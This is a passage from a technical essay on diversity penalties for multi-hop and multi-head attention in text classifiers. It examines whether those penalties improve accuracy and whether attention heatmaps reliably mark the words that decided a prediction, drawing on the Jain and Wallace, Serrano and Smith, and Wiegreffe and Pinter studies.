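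Pass-through avoids the penalty, as Tutek and Šnajder acknowledged. The penalty's slope suggests that it even favours pass-through. At the last step, the newest summary has no weight in any earlier row, so aⱼₜ is 0 and the slope with respect to that summary's score is negative whenever the rows overlap. Training on the penalty alone would therefore keep raising the score. Only the classification loss can counteract this, when the later steps need new words to predict the class.

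The penalty was also small in absolute terms. Tutek and Šnajder set γ to 0.0003 in their best models, so putting all the attention on the same word in three steps added 0.0003 to the loss. Raising the probability of the correct class from 0.9000 to 0.9003 lowers the usual classification loss, −ln p, by about the same amount. A penalty this small can affect which attention map the model learns when several predict almost equally well, but it can hardly make the steps attend to different words when repetition helps the prediction.

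### Lin and colleagues' penalty

Lin and colleagues had already used the same table of dot products in 2017, but they included the diagonal:

P = ‖AAᵀ − I‖²_F

I is the identity matrix, with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The squared Frobenius norm, written ‖·‖²_F, is the sum of all squared entries. Written out, the penalty has two parts:

P = Σ_{i≠j} (aᵢ·aⱼ)² + Σᵢ (aᵢ·aᵢ − 1)²

The first sum grows with the overlap between hops. The second is 0 only if the squared weights in every row sum to 1. Since the weights themselves also sum to 1, each row must then have a single weight of 1 and zeros everywhere else, which means each hop attends to only one word.

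In map (a), all three hops attend to the same word, so the overlap part is 6 and the diagonal part is 0. For map (b), the overlap part is 6 × 0.2² = 0.24 and the diagonal part is 3 × (0.2 − 1)² = 1.92, for a total of 2.16. The total for map (d) is 0. Pass-through can't occur among parallel hops.

Nearly 90% of the penalty for map (b) thus comes from the flatness of the rows. With 200 words the total rises to 2.97, of which the overlap contributes 0.00015. Unlike the IRAM penalty, this one stays large for long uniform maps, but because each row is flat rather than because the rows are alike. Even hops that share no words can be penalised. If three hops each spread their weight evenly over a different three-word phrase, the diagonal part is 3 × (1/3 − 1)² = 1.33.

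Lin and colleagues wanted this concentration because they thought each hop should represent a single aspect of the meaning. They considered KL divergence the best way to evaluate diversity, but decided against training with it, partly because rewarding large divergences would separate the hops without making any of them narrower. Training with it was also unstable, which they suspected was because maximising many divergences at once drove large numbers of attention weights towards 0. Their own penalty needed only a third of the computation that KL did.

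Suppose one hop has a weight of 0.99 on "dull" and 0.01 on "not", and another hop has the reverse. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence between them is 4.5. Shrinking the small weights from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises it to 9.2, although the heatmap would look the same. Because the divergence has no upper limit, training that rewards it can keep increasing it after the hops have separated.

Bounding the reward would avoid that. *Spatio-Temporal Progressive Attention Model for EEG Classification in Rapid Serial Visual Presentation* (2025), which classifies recordings of brain activity, instead penalises exp(−KL), which is 1 for identical maps and approaches 0 as they diverge. In the example above it is already 0.011, so shrinking the small weights further would barely reduce the penalty.

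Li, Bak and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity Regularized Spatiotemporal Attention for Video-based Person Re-identification*, kept the form of Lin and colleagues' penalty but replaced every weight with its square root. Their model matches images of pedestrians from different cameras, and several attention maps should each find a different body part. If R contains the square roots of the entries of A, the penalty is ‖RRᵀ − I‖²_F. Each diagonal entry of RRᵀ adds up the original weights of one row, so it is always 1 and drops out. An off-diagonal entry is

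Σₜ √(aᵢₜaⱼₜ)

With square roots, the measure is 1 for any two identical rows, however flat they are. Li, Bak and colleagues objected that the version without square roots pushes each map into a single cell of the image, whereas theirs allows a map to cover a large region such as an upper body. A comparable case in text is a phrase like "far too long", which no single word can represent unless the encoder adds information from the other words.

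*CARE* (Wen, Shao and Lei, 2026) uses separate terms for overlap and narrowness in an image classifier, so designers can set the strength of each independently. Its diversity term, with a coefficient of 0.05, is the mean cosine between all pairs of heads for the correct class. Because this term is an average, it does not grow with the number of heads. An entropy term, with a coefficient of 0.01, makes the four heads with the highest peaks narrower.

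For three rows, the four formulas give these values when applied to the invented maps:

| Penalty, without its coefficient | (a) One word | (b) Uniform, 5 words | (b) Uniform, 200 words | (c) Pass-through | (d) Different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutek and Šnajder | 1 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Lin and colleagues | 6 | 2.16 | 2.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Li, Bak and colleagues | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Wen and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

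The square-root and cosine versions solve the problem of diffuse repetition. None of the formulas would detect pass-through in a model like IRAM. For that, a designer would need to add a term that limits the weight on earlier summaries but still allows some, because IRAM also uses those summaries to carry information forward.

The coefficients differ as much as the formulas. Lin and colleagues used 1.0 for their tweet and review classifiers and 0.3 for judging whether one sentence follows from another. As printed, their penalty reaches 30 × 29 = 870 if all 30 hops of the age classifier attend to one word. Thirty uniform hops over a 20-word tweet still give about 29, while guessing evenly among the five age ranges gives a classification loss of 1.6. The penalty can't reach 0 on that tweet because 30 hops can't each attend to a different word when there are only 20. This is strong pressure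 on the shape of the maps compared with IRAM's coefficient of 0.0003, and a classifier trained under it may spread its hops over words it doesn't need.

*Multi-Level Structured Self-Attentions for Distantly Supervised Relation Extraction* (Du, Han and colleagues, 2018) uses the formula unchanged. Its classifier identifies the relation between two named entities, such as a person and a place, from several sentences that mention both. The penalty applies to the attention over words but not to the separate hops that select among the sentences. The model averages those sentence-level hops into one distribution, so a single hop could in principle provide the same weights.

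### Penalties on parameters and summaries

Penalties can also act on other parts of the model. Chen, Ling and Zhu (2018), in *Enhancing Sentence Embedding with Generalized Pooling*, compared three places for them in a recurrent classifier with five hops. Each hop in this classifier has a separate attention distribution for every entry of the hidden states. With 600 entries, one hop therefore has 600 distributions over the words. The penalty has the same form in each case:

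P = μ Σ_{i<j} max(λ − dᵢⱼ, 0)

The squared distance dᵢⱼ compares two hops by their parameter matrices, attention weights or summaries. Once dᵢⱼ exceeds λ, the pair adds nothing to the penalty. Identical hops incur the full amount whether their attention is sharp or flat. Chen and colleagues set λ to 1 and chose μ separately for each dataset.

However, a threshold of 1 is easy to exceed in such a large model. In the classifiers for tweets and Yelp reviews, the penalised parameter matrix has 300 × 600 = 180,000 entries, so two of these matrices reach a squared distance of 1 if their corresponding entries differ by about 0.0024 on average. If the starting values were independent with a standard deviation of 0.05, the squared distance would be about 900. The penalty would then be 0 from the start and would stay there unless training made the matrices nearly identical.

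Different parameters also don't guarantee different attention. The hidden units in each hop's scoring network have an arbitrary order. Reordering one hop's units, along with their connections, rearranges its parameter matrix without changing any attention weight. Two hops with identical heatmaps could therefore have parameters different enough to avoid the penalty.

The threshold is also low for the attention weights. Two distributions that each put all their weight on a different word have a squared distance of 2, so two hops can exceed the threshold by differing in only one of their 600 distributions.

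Penalising the summaries is more direct because the classifier receives them as input. Neighbouring hidden states often contain much the same information, so two hops can attend to different words and still produce similar summaries. Unlike a penalty on attention weights, a penalty on summaries would account for this redundancy. But two vectors of 600 entries reach a squared distance of 1 when their entries differ by only about 0.04 on average.

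### Penalties on transformer heads

Li, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Head Attention with Disagreement Regularization*, brought the idea to transformers for machine translation. Each transformer head first turns the hidden states into its own value vectors. It then computes an attention distribution for every word of the sentence and uses these distributions to average the value vectors into outputs. Li, Tu and colleagues defined a disagreement score for each of these parts, which training increases:

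D(values) = −(1/H²) Σᵢ Σⱼ cos(Vᵢ, Vⱼ)

D(positions) = −(1/H²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |Aᵢ ⊙ Aⱼ|

D(outputs) = −(1/H²) Σᵢ Σⱼ cos(Oᵢ, Oⱼ)

H is the number of heads, eight in this experiment. The symbol ⊙ stands for multiplying two attention maps cell by cell, and the bars for adding up the results. Li, Tu and colleagues reported the scores as exp(D), so that higher values mean more disagreement, and gave 1 as the maximum. For the layers that process the source sentence, they measured the following on validation data:

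| Term added in training | exp(D), values | exp(D), positions | exp(D), outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.882 | 0.007 | 0.881 |
| Values | 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.935 |
| Positions | 0.882 | 0.219 | 0.882 |
| Outputs | 0.989 | 0.006 | 0.997 |

Training the heads to attend to different positions left the scores for values and outputs almost unchanged, and training them to produce different outputs didn't make them attend to different positions. A penalty on attention maps may therefore do little to diversify the heads' outputs. Li, Tu and colleagues also concluded from the score of 0.007 that almost all heads attend to the same positions and differ in their representations instead.

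The formula for positions doesn't support that conclusion. Its double sum compares each head with itself as well as with the others, and it adds up every row of the attention map, with one row per token (a word or part of a word). Suppose eight heads never overlap and each puts all its weight on one position in every row. In a sentence of 40 tokens, the self-comparisons alone give D = −40/8 = −5, and exp(−5) is about 0.007. The observed score is therefore compatible with no overlap between heads.

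The same formula also gives flat attention a high score. Eight identical uniform heads have a dot product of 1/40 in each of the 40 rows, so D is −1 and exp(D) is 0.37. This is the highest score possible for self-attention at any sentence length, even though the heads repeat each other completely. The rise from 0.007 to 0.219 may therefore reflect flatter maps, more distinct maps or both.

Comparing each head with itself also affects the other two scores. Each of eight perpendicular heads has a cosine of 1 with itself and 0 with the others, so D is −1/8 and exp(D) is 0.882. The model without any added term already scored 0.882 for its values and almost the same for its outputs. With the output term, the score of 0.997 means that different heads have an average cosine of about −0.14, which is an angle of roughly 98 degrees. Li, Tu and colleagues described these vectors as almost perpendicular,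 but by this arithmetic that description also fits the model without the term.

Cosines between values or outputs have another loophole, because each head has its own coordinates. Multiplying a head's value vectors by −1 reverses its outputs, but if the next layer also reverses the weights it applies to that head, the transformer computes exactly what it did before. If four of eight identical heads were reversed this way, the cosines would add up to 0 and the disagreement score would be a perfect 1. A penalty on attention maps doesn't have this problem, because attention weights can't be negative.

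*Regularized Attentive Capsule Network for Overlapped Relation Extraction* (2020) applied a cosine penalty between head outputs in a text classifier for sentences that express several relations at once. *Repulsive Attention* (2020) treats the heads as samples in a form of Bayesian inference, where a repulsive force keeps the samples apart. It argues that adding a cosine term to the loss does not formally guarantee this repulsion. In its experiments, correcting the gradient and adding a smoothing factor improved performance over the standard penalty.

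*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) also avoids the problem of coordinates, by measuring the similarity between the subspaces that the heads' weight matrices span. These subspaces stay the same when a head's coordinates are reversed or rotated. Weights don't vary from text to text, so this comparison needs no average over a dataset, but it cannot show whether two heads attend to the same words in a particular sentence.

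## Did the penalties improve the classifiers or only their heatmaps?

A strong enough overlap penalty separates the attention distributions, but the classifier's predictions may improve, worsen or stay the same. In 2017, Lin and colleagues trained their 30-hop classifier with and without the penalty. On Yelp, where the task is to predict a reviewer's star rating of a business, accuracy was 61.74% without the penalty and 64.21% with it. On the tweets with age labels (Age), accuracy was 79.27% without it and 80.45% with it. The third dataset was the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. There the penalty also made the hops more diverse, but accuracy was similar with and without it.

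The test sets contained 2,000 reviews and 4,000 tweets, so the gains amount to about 49 reviews and 47 tweets. Accuracy on a sample of texts varies by chance. If the two results came from independent samples of n texts, the standard error of their difference would be

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. This gives 1.53 points for Yelp and 0.90 for Age, so the gaps are about 1.6 and 1.3 standard errors. By the usual convention, a gap counts as significant from about 2. Combining the two gives (1.62 + 1.32)/√2 ≈ 2.1, but counting SNLI as a third test with a gap of zero brings this down to 1.7.

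Both versions classified the same texts, so comparing them text by text could be more sensitive. If exactly one version was right on 300 of the Yelp reviews, a gap of 49 reviews would be 49/√300 ≈ 2.8 standard errors. With 900 such reviews, it would be 1.6. Lin and colleagues don't report how many reviews only one version got right. They also report no repeated runs, although a network trained twice from different random starting values usually reaches somewhat different accuracies.

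Without the penalty, the 30-hop model did no better on Yelp than a bidirectional LSTM that used max pooling (taking the largest value of each entry across the text) instead of attention. Lin and colleagues' max-pooling baseline was also weak, scoring 61.99% on Yelp and 77.40% on Age. A year later, Chen and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on the same data splits, with different word vectors, a different optimiser and other changes, and got 65.00% and 82.30%. These changes raised the baseline by 3.0 and 4.9 points, which is more than the penalty's effect and enough to beat the penalised 30-hop model on both datasets.

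### Later comparisons

Chen and colleagues also tested their own five-hop classifier with and without penalties. Their tests included MultiNLI, a corpus similar to SNLI but with texts from ten genres, half of which are absent from the training data. *Repulsive Attention* compares a recurrent classifier with and without a regulariser that appears to be the usual diversity penalty. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the penalised results from Chen and colleagues are for the penalty on attention weights.

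| Source | Dataset | Without penalty | With penalty | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Yelp | 61.74 | 64.21 | +2.47 |
| Lin and colleagues | Age | 79.27 | 80.45 | +1.18 |
| Chen and colleagues | Yelp | 65.25 | 66.15 | +0.90 |
| Chen and colleagues | Age | 82.18 | 82.63 | +0.45 |
| Chen and colleagues | SNLI | 86.4 | 86.2 | −0.2 |
| Chen and colleagues | MultiNLI, same genres | 73.7 | 73.6 | −0.1 |
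| Chen and colleagues | MultiNLI, new genres | 73.4 | 73.8 | +0.4 |
| *Repulsive Attention* | Yelp | 69.3 | 70.2 | +0.9 |
| *Repulsive Attention* | Age | 81.47 | 81.30 | −0.17 |
| *Repulsive Attention* | SNLI | 83.79 | 84.55 | +0.76 |

Chen and colleagues' gains on Yelp and Age amount to 18 more texts classified correctly on each dataset, or about 0.6 and 0.5 standard errors. The penalised versions also had an advantage because Chen and colleagues tried five coefficients and kept the one that did best on development data, while the version without a penalty had no coefficient to choose. The best of five runs from the same distribution is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. If the runs really differ in quality, part of that lead carries over to the test set.

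Their penalty on parameters did better on Yelp, raising accuracy from 65.25% to 66.55%. But if the parameters had starting values of ordinary size, this penalty was probably zero throughout training, because its threshold is so easy to exceed. In that case, the 1.3-point gain would have come from differences between runs and from choosing among five of them.

Chen and colleagues report p < 0.00001 for their best penalised classifiers against simpler pooling methods on Yelp and Age. On Age, the penalised classifier gets 13 more tweets right than max pooling. Even if it also got right every tweet that max pooling did, a one-sided sign test would only give p = 2⁻¹³, or about 0.0001.

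The heatmaps changed much more clearly than the accuracy. Without a penalty, three of the five hops focused on "Martin" in a tweet quoting Martin Luther King, and the other two focused on "violent". With the penalty on attention weights, the hops varied far more. In *Repulsive Attention*, too, the measured distance between hops rose on all three datasets, including Age, where accuracy fell slightly. That paper's own method reached 82.55% accuracy on Age with a distance of 0.461, while the variant with the most separate hops reached 81.82% with a distance of 0.492.

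Yelp is the only dataset where accuracy rose in all three comparisons. Reviews tend to be longer than tweets or SNLI sentences, so separate hops may pick out more useful information from them, but none of these experiments tested that explanation.

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect different results in different models. In its simplified single-layer model, redundant heads cause lasting variance unless the normalisation of the attention weights suppresses them. In a related model of learning from examples in the input, redundant components become harmless in the limit.

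*Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) penalises overlap in the concepts a text classifier uses for different texts, rather than in its attention weights. The final model keeps the penalty only where it improved validation results. The penalty helped less on GoEmotions, a dataset of fine-grained emotion labels, because those labels often share the same evidence.

### IRAM's accuracy

Tutek and Šnajder tested their penalty on a basic version of IRAM and the two-class SST data. They trained each setting three times with different random seeds and reported the average and standard deviation. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation. If accuracies are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the observed value to about six times that value.

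Tutek and Šnajder varied the number of steps and the coefficient γ. Using more than three steps helped little on SST or IMDb, and they suspected that pass-through added some noise to the last summary. Tutek later reported that small changes in γ did not affect training or performance as long as γ was low enough. When comparing models with and without the penalty, Tutek and Šnajder called the attention weights "a more telling sign" of the difference than the accuracies.

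The best full IRAM model used three steps and γ = 0.0003. Its accuracy was 90.1% on two-class SST, 53.7% on five-class SST and 91.2% on IMDb. The strongest listed competitors reached 91.8%, 54.7% and 94.1%. The two-class SST test set has 1,821 sentences, so an accuracy near 90% has a standard error of about 0.7 points. IRAM's 90.1% is therefore indistinguishable from the 90.3% of another competitor, a classifier with pretrained contextual word vectors.

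These scores show that a penalised classifier can perform well, but not how much of that performance comes from the penalty rather than the encoder. In their ablation study, Tutek and Šnajder removed only additions to the encoder, never an attention step or the penalty. Accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.3% without the character vectors, to 89.3% without the layer that adjusts the word vectors, to 89.8% without the layer that prepares the first query, and to 88.7% without any of the three.

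The usual classification loss is 0.105 when the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9. With this coefficient, the penalty for one sentence is at most 0.3% of that loss. But Tutek and Šnajder trained on batches of 32 or 64 sentences and don't say how they scaled the penalty over a batch. If they summed the penalty over 64 sentences but averaged the classification loss, the penalty could reach 0.019, or 18% of the loss.

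If they averaged both, the small coefficient limits how much the penalty could change the fit to the training data. Let L be the average classification loss and R the average penalty before multiplication by γ, which is at most 1 for three steps. Suppose training finds the best parameters A without the penalty and B with it. Since B minimises L + γR,

L(B) + γR(B) ≤ L(A) + γR(A)

and since A minimises L,

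0 ≤ L(B) − L(A) ≤ γ(R(A) − R(B)) ≤ 0.0003

Repeated and separate attention would then fit the training sentences almost equally well, and the penalty would only have determined which one the classifier learned. Training doesn't reliably find the best parameters, though, so the penalty could still have led to a better solution. Two solutions that fit the training data equally well can also perform differently on new sentences. Still, a large change in the heatmap would not mean that the classifier needed the new pattern.

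### Three kinds of sentences

After adding the penalty, Tutek and Šnajder examined heatmaps of sentences from the SST test set and described three types.

In a simple sentence with only one sentiment, the first step attended to the words. Steps 2 and 3 put most of their weight on earlier summaries. Tutek and Šnajder took this as a sign that the sentence needed no further steps.

In a sentence with a negation, the first step spread its weight over all the words except the negating one. The second step combined the negating word with the first step's summary, which the paper interprets as reversing the sentiment.

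The third example contained both praise and criticism. The first step focused on the positive words, and a later step combined its result with negative words such as "tortured" and "unsettling". The model could then weigh the praise against the criticism.

The designers had hoped for these patterns, but Tutek and Šnajder selected the examples because they were interesting, and they don't report how common each pattern is. The Croatian summary of Tutek's thesis describes the examples as randomly chosen from the validation sets, but the thesis chapter on IRAM and the original paper both describe three cases picked out from the test set.

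### Why a changed map is weak evidence

With an overlap penalty, the loss is lower when rows differ, so training with a strong enough penalty will produce different rows whether or not they help the classifier. Using those rows as evidence that the steps now do useful work would be circular.

In the negation example, the first step gives weight to every word except the negating one, so only that word and the new summary have little or no weight in the first row. The penalty alone would push the second step towards these two positions, which are the ones it attended to. Similarly, if the first step attends to the positive words, the penalty pushes later steps towards whatever is left.

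However, the penalty doesn't determine how the steps divide the sentence. It would be just as low if one step took the first half and the next step took the second. A division by sentiment therefore suggests that the classification loss also influenced the steps. Because SST has a sentiment label for every phrase, researchers could count how often the steps separate positive from negative words and compare this with random divisions of the same sentences. A higher count than in the random divisions would be better evidence than three chosen heatmaps, though it would still not show that the division improves predictions.

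Separate rows can also have little apparent use. Du and colleagues used Lin and colleagues' penalty in their classifier for relations between named entities and printed a heatmap with nine hops for a phrase about someone born in Baltimore, Maryland. The hops put weights of around 0.98 on different positions, but four of the nine focused on blank padding, which the program adds to bring short texts up to 70 positions. Because each blank counts as a separate position, hops can avoid overlap by attending to different blanks. The state at a blank may still hold information from the rest of the sentence, so these hops may be useful, but the heatmap is not evidence that they are.

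Du and colleagues' classifier outperformed one with a single attention distribution over the words. When both could use all the available sentences, its mean precision among the top-ranked results was 81.5%, compared with 76.6% for the other classifier. But the two classifiers also had different recurrent encoders, and Du and colleagues didn't test their model without the penalty.

Some penalties can also be satisfied trivially by uniform attention. *Building The Ph(ysical)AI Layer Of Machine Intelligence* (2026) penalises the covariance between heads, computed from centred attention weights. Uniform rows become zero when centred, so they have no covariance with anything. The paper warns that too strong a penalty can shrink the queries and keys, the vectors that a head compares to obtain its scores, until attention becomes uniform. It adds a second term to maintain variance within each head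 and a safeguard against the shrinking.

### Tests that don't depend on the heatmap

Experimenters can test a step directly by removing it from the trained classifier and counting how many predictions change. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews such experiments on transformer heads and reports that some heads with readable patterns were not needed, while others with harder-to-interpret patterns were critical.

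*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes two ways to remove a transformer head. Full ablation sets the head's output to zero, which can also change the attention weights in later layers. Pattern-preserving ablation processes the text twice, recording all attention weights the first time and reusing them the second time with the head off. Later heads then attend to the same positions as before, and only the content they receive changes. The two methods gave similar results in that study.

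The penalties might not improve the classifier in IRAM, where an early step can affect the prediction through its summary or the next query. Setting the first summary to zero while keeping the recorded weights of steps 2 and 3 would test whether the summary's content matters. Keeping the summary but withholding it from the GRU would test whether it guides the later steps. However, the network never received a vector of zeros like this in training, so some errors could come from the unfamiliar input. Shuffling the first step's attention weights over the words, or using the first summary from another sentence, would reduce this problem.

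If the second step in the negation example reverses the sentiment, the classifier should assign opposite classes to the first and final summaries. Checking this for every negated sentence in the test set would show whether the model's computation matches the logic that appears in the heatmap.

Removing a step shows whether the trained classifier depends on it, but a classifier trained without that step might have done just as well. A fair test would train a one-step model of equal size several times and compare its accuracy with the multi-step model's. This is easy for IRAM because all steps share their parameters, so a one-step version lacks only the GRU. Tutek lists one to five steps among the settings considered, and the basic model did better with three. This result supports the extra steps more directly than the heatmaps do, although it comes from only three runs per setting.

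Size is harder to control in Lin and colleagues' classifier, because its fully connected layer grows with the number of hops. They also tested a smaller version that kept all 30 hops but removed most of that layer's connections. On Age, this cut the model from 73.2 million parameters to 2.1 million and its accuracy from 80.45% to 77.32%. That 3.1-point loss is more than twice the gain from the penalty. Some of the advantage of many hops over one may therefore come from the larger layer.

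Their penalty narrows each hop's attention as well as separating the hops, so the experiment needs one more control. With a single hop, there is no overlap to penalize, and the penalty reduces to (a·a − 1)², which only rewards narrow attention. Training one-hop models with and without this term would measure the effect of narrowing alone. If accuracy rose as much as it did with 30 hops, separating the hops would not be needed to explain the gain.

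## Do high weights mark the words that decided a prediction?

Experimenters can test a word much as they test an attention step, by removing it and checking whether the prediction changes. If high attention weights mark the decisive words, the prediction should depend more on those words than on the others. In 2019, several groups tested this on recurrent classifiers and disagreed, partly because they expected different things from an explanation.

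Jain and Wallace argued that if high weights mark the words that decided a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They concluded that standard attention met neither condition consistently in classifying texts, answering questions or comparing two sentences.

### Agreement with other measures

Jain and Wallace compared the weights with two other measures. The gradient measure is the rate at which the output responds to a small change in a word's input, with the attention weights held constant. The leave-one-out measure is the change in the output after deleting the word and running the classifier again. Each measure ranks the words of a text, and Kendall's τ compares two such rankings:

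τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a τ of 1 and unrelated ones a τ of about 0. With a τ of 0.36, the two rankings put 68% of the pairs in the same order.

The first version of Jain and Wallace's preprint gives the averages below. Each is a range because Jain and Wallace calculated the average separately for each predicted class. The last column is the share of texts in which the correlation with the gradient measure was statistically significant. One news task is to distinguish hockey from baseball, and the other is to distinguish world news from business news. The two medical tasks use hospital discharge summaries.

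| Dataset | Words per text | τ with gradient | τ with leave-one-out | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 19 | 0.31–0.37 | 0.27–0.28 | 42–52% |
| IMDb | 179 | 0.34–0.36 | 0.30–0.33 | 98–99% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | 0.11–0.18 | 0.08–0.16 | 47–61% |
| AG News | 36 | 0.40–0.41 | 0.33–0.39 | 89–92% |
| Diabetes | 1,858 | 0.31–0.36 | 0.24–0.29 | 100% |
| Anemia | 2,188 | 0.48–0.50 | 0.47–0.49 | 100% |

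The last column depends heavily on text length. In a 19-word sentence, τ has to exceed about 0.33 to be significant at the 5% level, but in a 179-word review 0.10 is enough. This is why SST and IMDb have very different shares of significant correlations even though the correlations themselves are similar. Jain and Wallace attributed the consistent results on medical records to words such as "diabetic" that point directly to a class, but in texts of 2,000 words even a τ of 0.03 would be significant.

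A heatmap can also be useful when τ is low, because τ counts every pair of words equally. Suppose ten words decide the class of a 179-word review, and the attention weights rank those ten correctly above all the others. If the other 169 words are in random order, τ is only about 0.11, since 89% of the pairs consist of two unimportant words. The correlations therefore show that the full rankings differ, but not whether the darkest words are the wrong ones.

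### Different weights, same output

To test their second condition, Jain and Wallace kept each text's hidden states fixed and shuffled its attention weights across the positions 100 times. They recorded the median change in the output, which for two classes is the change in probability. The median change was 0.006 for the scathing film review where "waste" stood out. The output also changed little for many other texts, including some where a single word had a very large weight, but it changed considerably for the positive class in the diabetes task.

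Small changes in probability are hard to interpret when the classifier is already confident, because the sigmoid function is nearly flat near 0 and 1. The review's original probability was 0.01. Raising it by 0.006 takes an increase of about 0.48 in the summary's evidence, enough to move an undecided prediction from 0.50 to 0.62. So the shuffled weights may have changed the summary more than the output suggests.

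Jain and Wallace then searched each text for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones without changing the output by more than 0.01:

maximise JS(α̃, α) subject to |ŷ(α̃) − ŷ(α)| ≤ 0.01

Here α is the original distribution, α̃ the new one and ŷ the predicted probability. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is at most about 0.69 with natural logarithms, and for many texts the search found weights with a high divergence. In the scathing review, the new weights highlighted "was" instead of "waste" and the probability stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words could not both be responsible for the prediction, and that highlighting either one would be misleading.

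In a two-class model such weights are easy to construct. The invented review "the film is not dull" had a weight of 0.62 on "dull" and 0.23 on "not", and the evidence in its summary was 1.63. Putting 0.74 on "not" and 0.26 on "dull" gives

0.74 × 1.5 + 0.26 × 2.0 = 1.63

The darkest cell is now a different word, but the probability is still 0.84. In a 179-word review, the weights only have to sum to 1 and produce the same total evidence, and usually very many sets of weights do both. Here the hidden states of both words contain evidence for the positive class, so the second heatmap does not prove the first one wrong.

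### Removing weights until the class changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith tested a weaker claim, that a weight reflects the importance of the hidden state it multiplies. They did not test how that state relates to the original word. Their classifiers assigned star ratings to reviews or topics to questions, with five or ten classes. Some attended to the words within each sentence and then to the sentences, while others attended to all the words of a text at once. Serrano and Smith set chosen weights in the last attention layer to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 1, so that the summary would not shrink in a way that never occurred in training.

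Serrano and Smith began by removing only the highest weight and comparing the effect with that of removing a random one. Removing the highest weight nearly always changed the output probabilities more, and most exceptions occurred where the two weights were close. But the effects were often almost equal even when the weights differed by 0.4. In the recurrent models that attend to sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84% to 90% of the texts. This surprised them because those texts had only about 4 to 16 sentences on average.

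The algebra of a two-class model explains how a high weight can have a small effect. If position t has weight αₜ, removing it and rescaling the others changes the evidence in the summary by

Δ = αₜ/(1 − αₜ) · (θ·s − θ·hₜ)

The effect of removing a word depends on its weight and on how far the evidence at its position differs from the average θ·s. In the invented review, removing "dull" lowers the evidence from 1.63 to 1.01 and the probability from 0.84 to 0.73. The classifier still predicts a positive review because the remaining evidence is positive too. If every position contained the same evidence, removing any one of them would have no effect, however large its weight.

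Serrano and Smith next removed weights one after another until the predicted class changed. A good ranking of importance should need few removals. They compared four orders:

- random order;
- attention weight, from highest to lowest;
- the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight;
- the product of this gradient and the attention weight.

Removals in order of attention usually changed the predicted class sooner than removals in random order, but removals in order of gradient were often faster than both. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the texts. In all 16, the gradient order was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order was. Ranking by the product of attention and gradient often needed slightly fewer removals than ranking by gradient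 alone. None of these orders is certain to find the smallest set of removals that changes the class, so the comparison shows only that there is often a smaller set than the one found by attention.

In some recurrent models, the class of a typical text changed only after nearly all the attention weights were removed. In such cases, the decision doesn't depend on the few darkest words in the heatmap, since the classifier can reach it without them. Models without an encoder needed far fewer removals, and in those models the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better. The encoder therefore seems to be part of the cause.

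Serrano and Smith concluded that attention "noisily predicts" the importance of the inputs to the attention layer. This is a milder claim than the title of Jain and Wallace's paper, but it still means that a heatmap alone can't justify a decision.

### An explanation or the explanation?

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the comparison with gradients and leave-one-out scores convincing but objected to the adversarial search. The search sets the attention weights directly, although in a working classifier a trained component computes them from the hidden states. It also finds a separate set of weights for each text. Jain and Wallace had therefore not shown that any single model would produce those weights across a dataset.

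Wiegreffe and Pinter's second objection was that "existence does not entail exclusivity". They regarded attention as offering one explanation, not the only one, so it isn't proved false when other weights lead to the same prediction. A reader who wants a plausible account of a decision can accept several. The objection is weaker when a heatmap is meant to be faithful, because presenting "waste" as the reason is then a claim about what this particular classifier computed.

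Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own. The simplest was to train the same classifier with uniform weights. They argued that if it performs equally well, the classifier isn't using the attention mechanism's capacity, and the attention weights can explain little. With uniform weights, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall for the positive class, fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. They therefore excluded both datasets from the later tests, but kept SST as a borderline case.

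"Attention is not not Explanation" retrained the classifier from eight random starting points to measure how much attention maps vary without an adversary. On SST, the maps stayed surprisingly similar. For patients without diabetes, they varied so much that Jain and Wallace's adversarial maps were less remarkable.

In their third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter transferred the learned weights to a simpler classifier that processes each word without access to its neighbours. They fixed the weights for each text and trained the rest of the classifier. The table gives F1 scores for both kinds of classifier. The adversarial weights come from the fourth test, in which they trained a whole model to produce unusual weights.

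| Classifier and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent, uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple, weights from the recurrent classifier | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
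| Simple, adversarial weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple classifier did better with the recurrent classifier's weights than with uniform weights or weights it learned itself. On IMDb, it matched the recurrent classifier. This is good evidence that the recurrent classifier's weights are not arbitrary and tend to fall on informative words. The adversarial weights did much worse, except on the anemia data.

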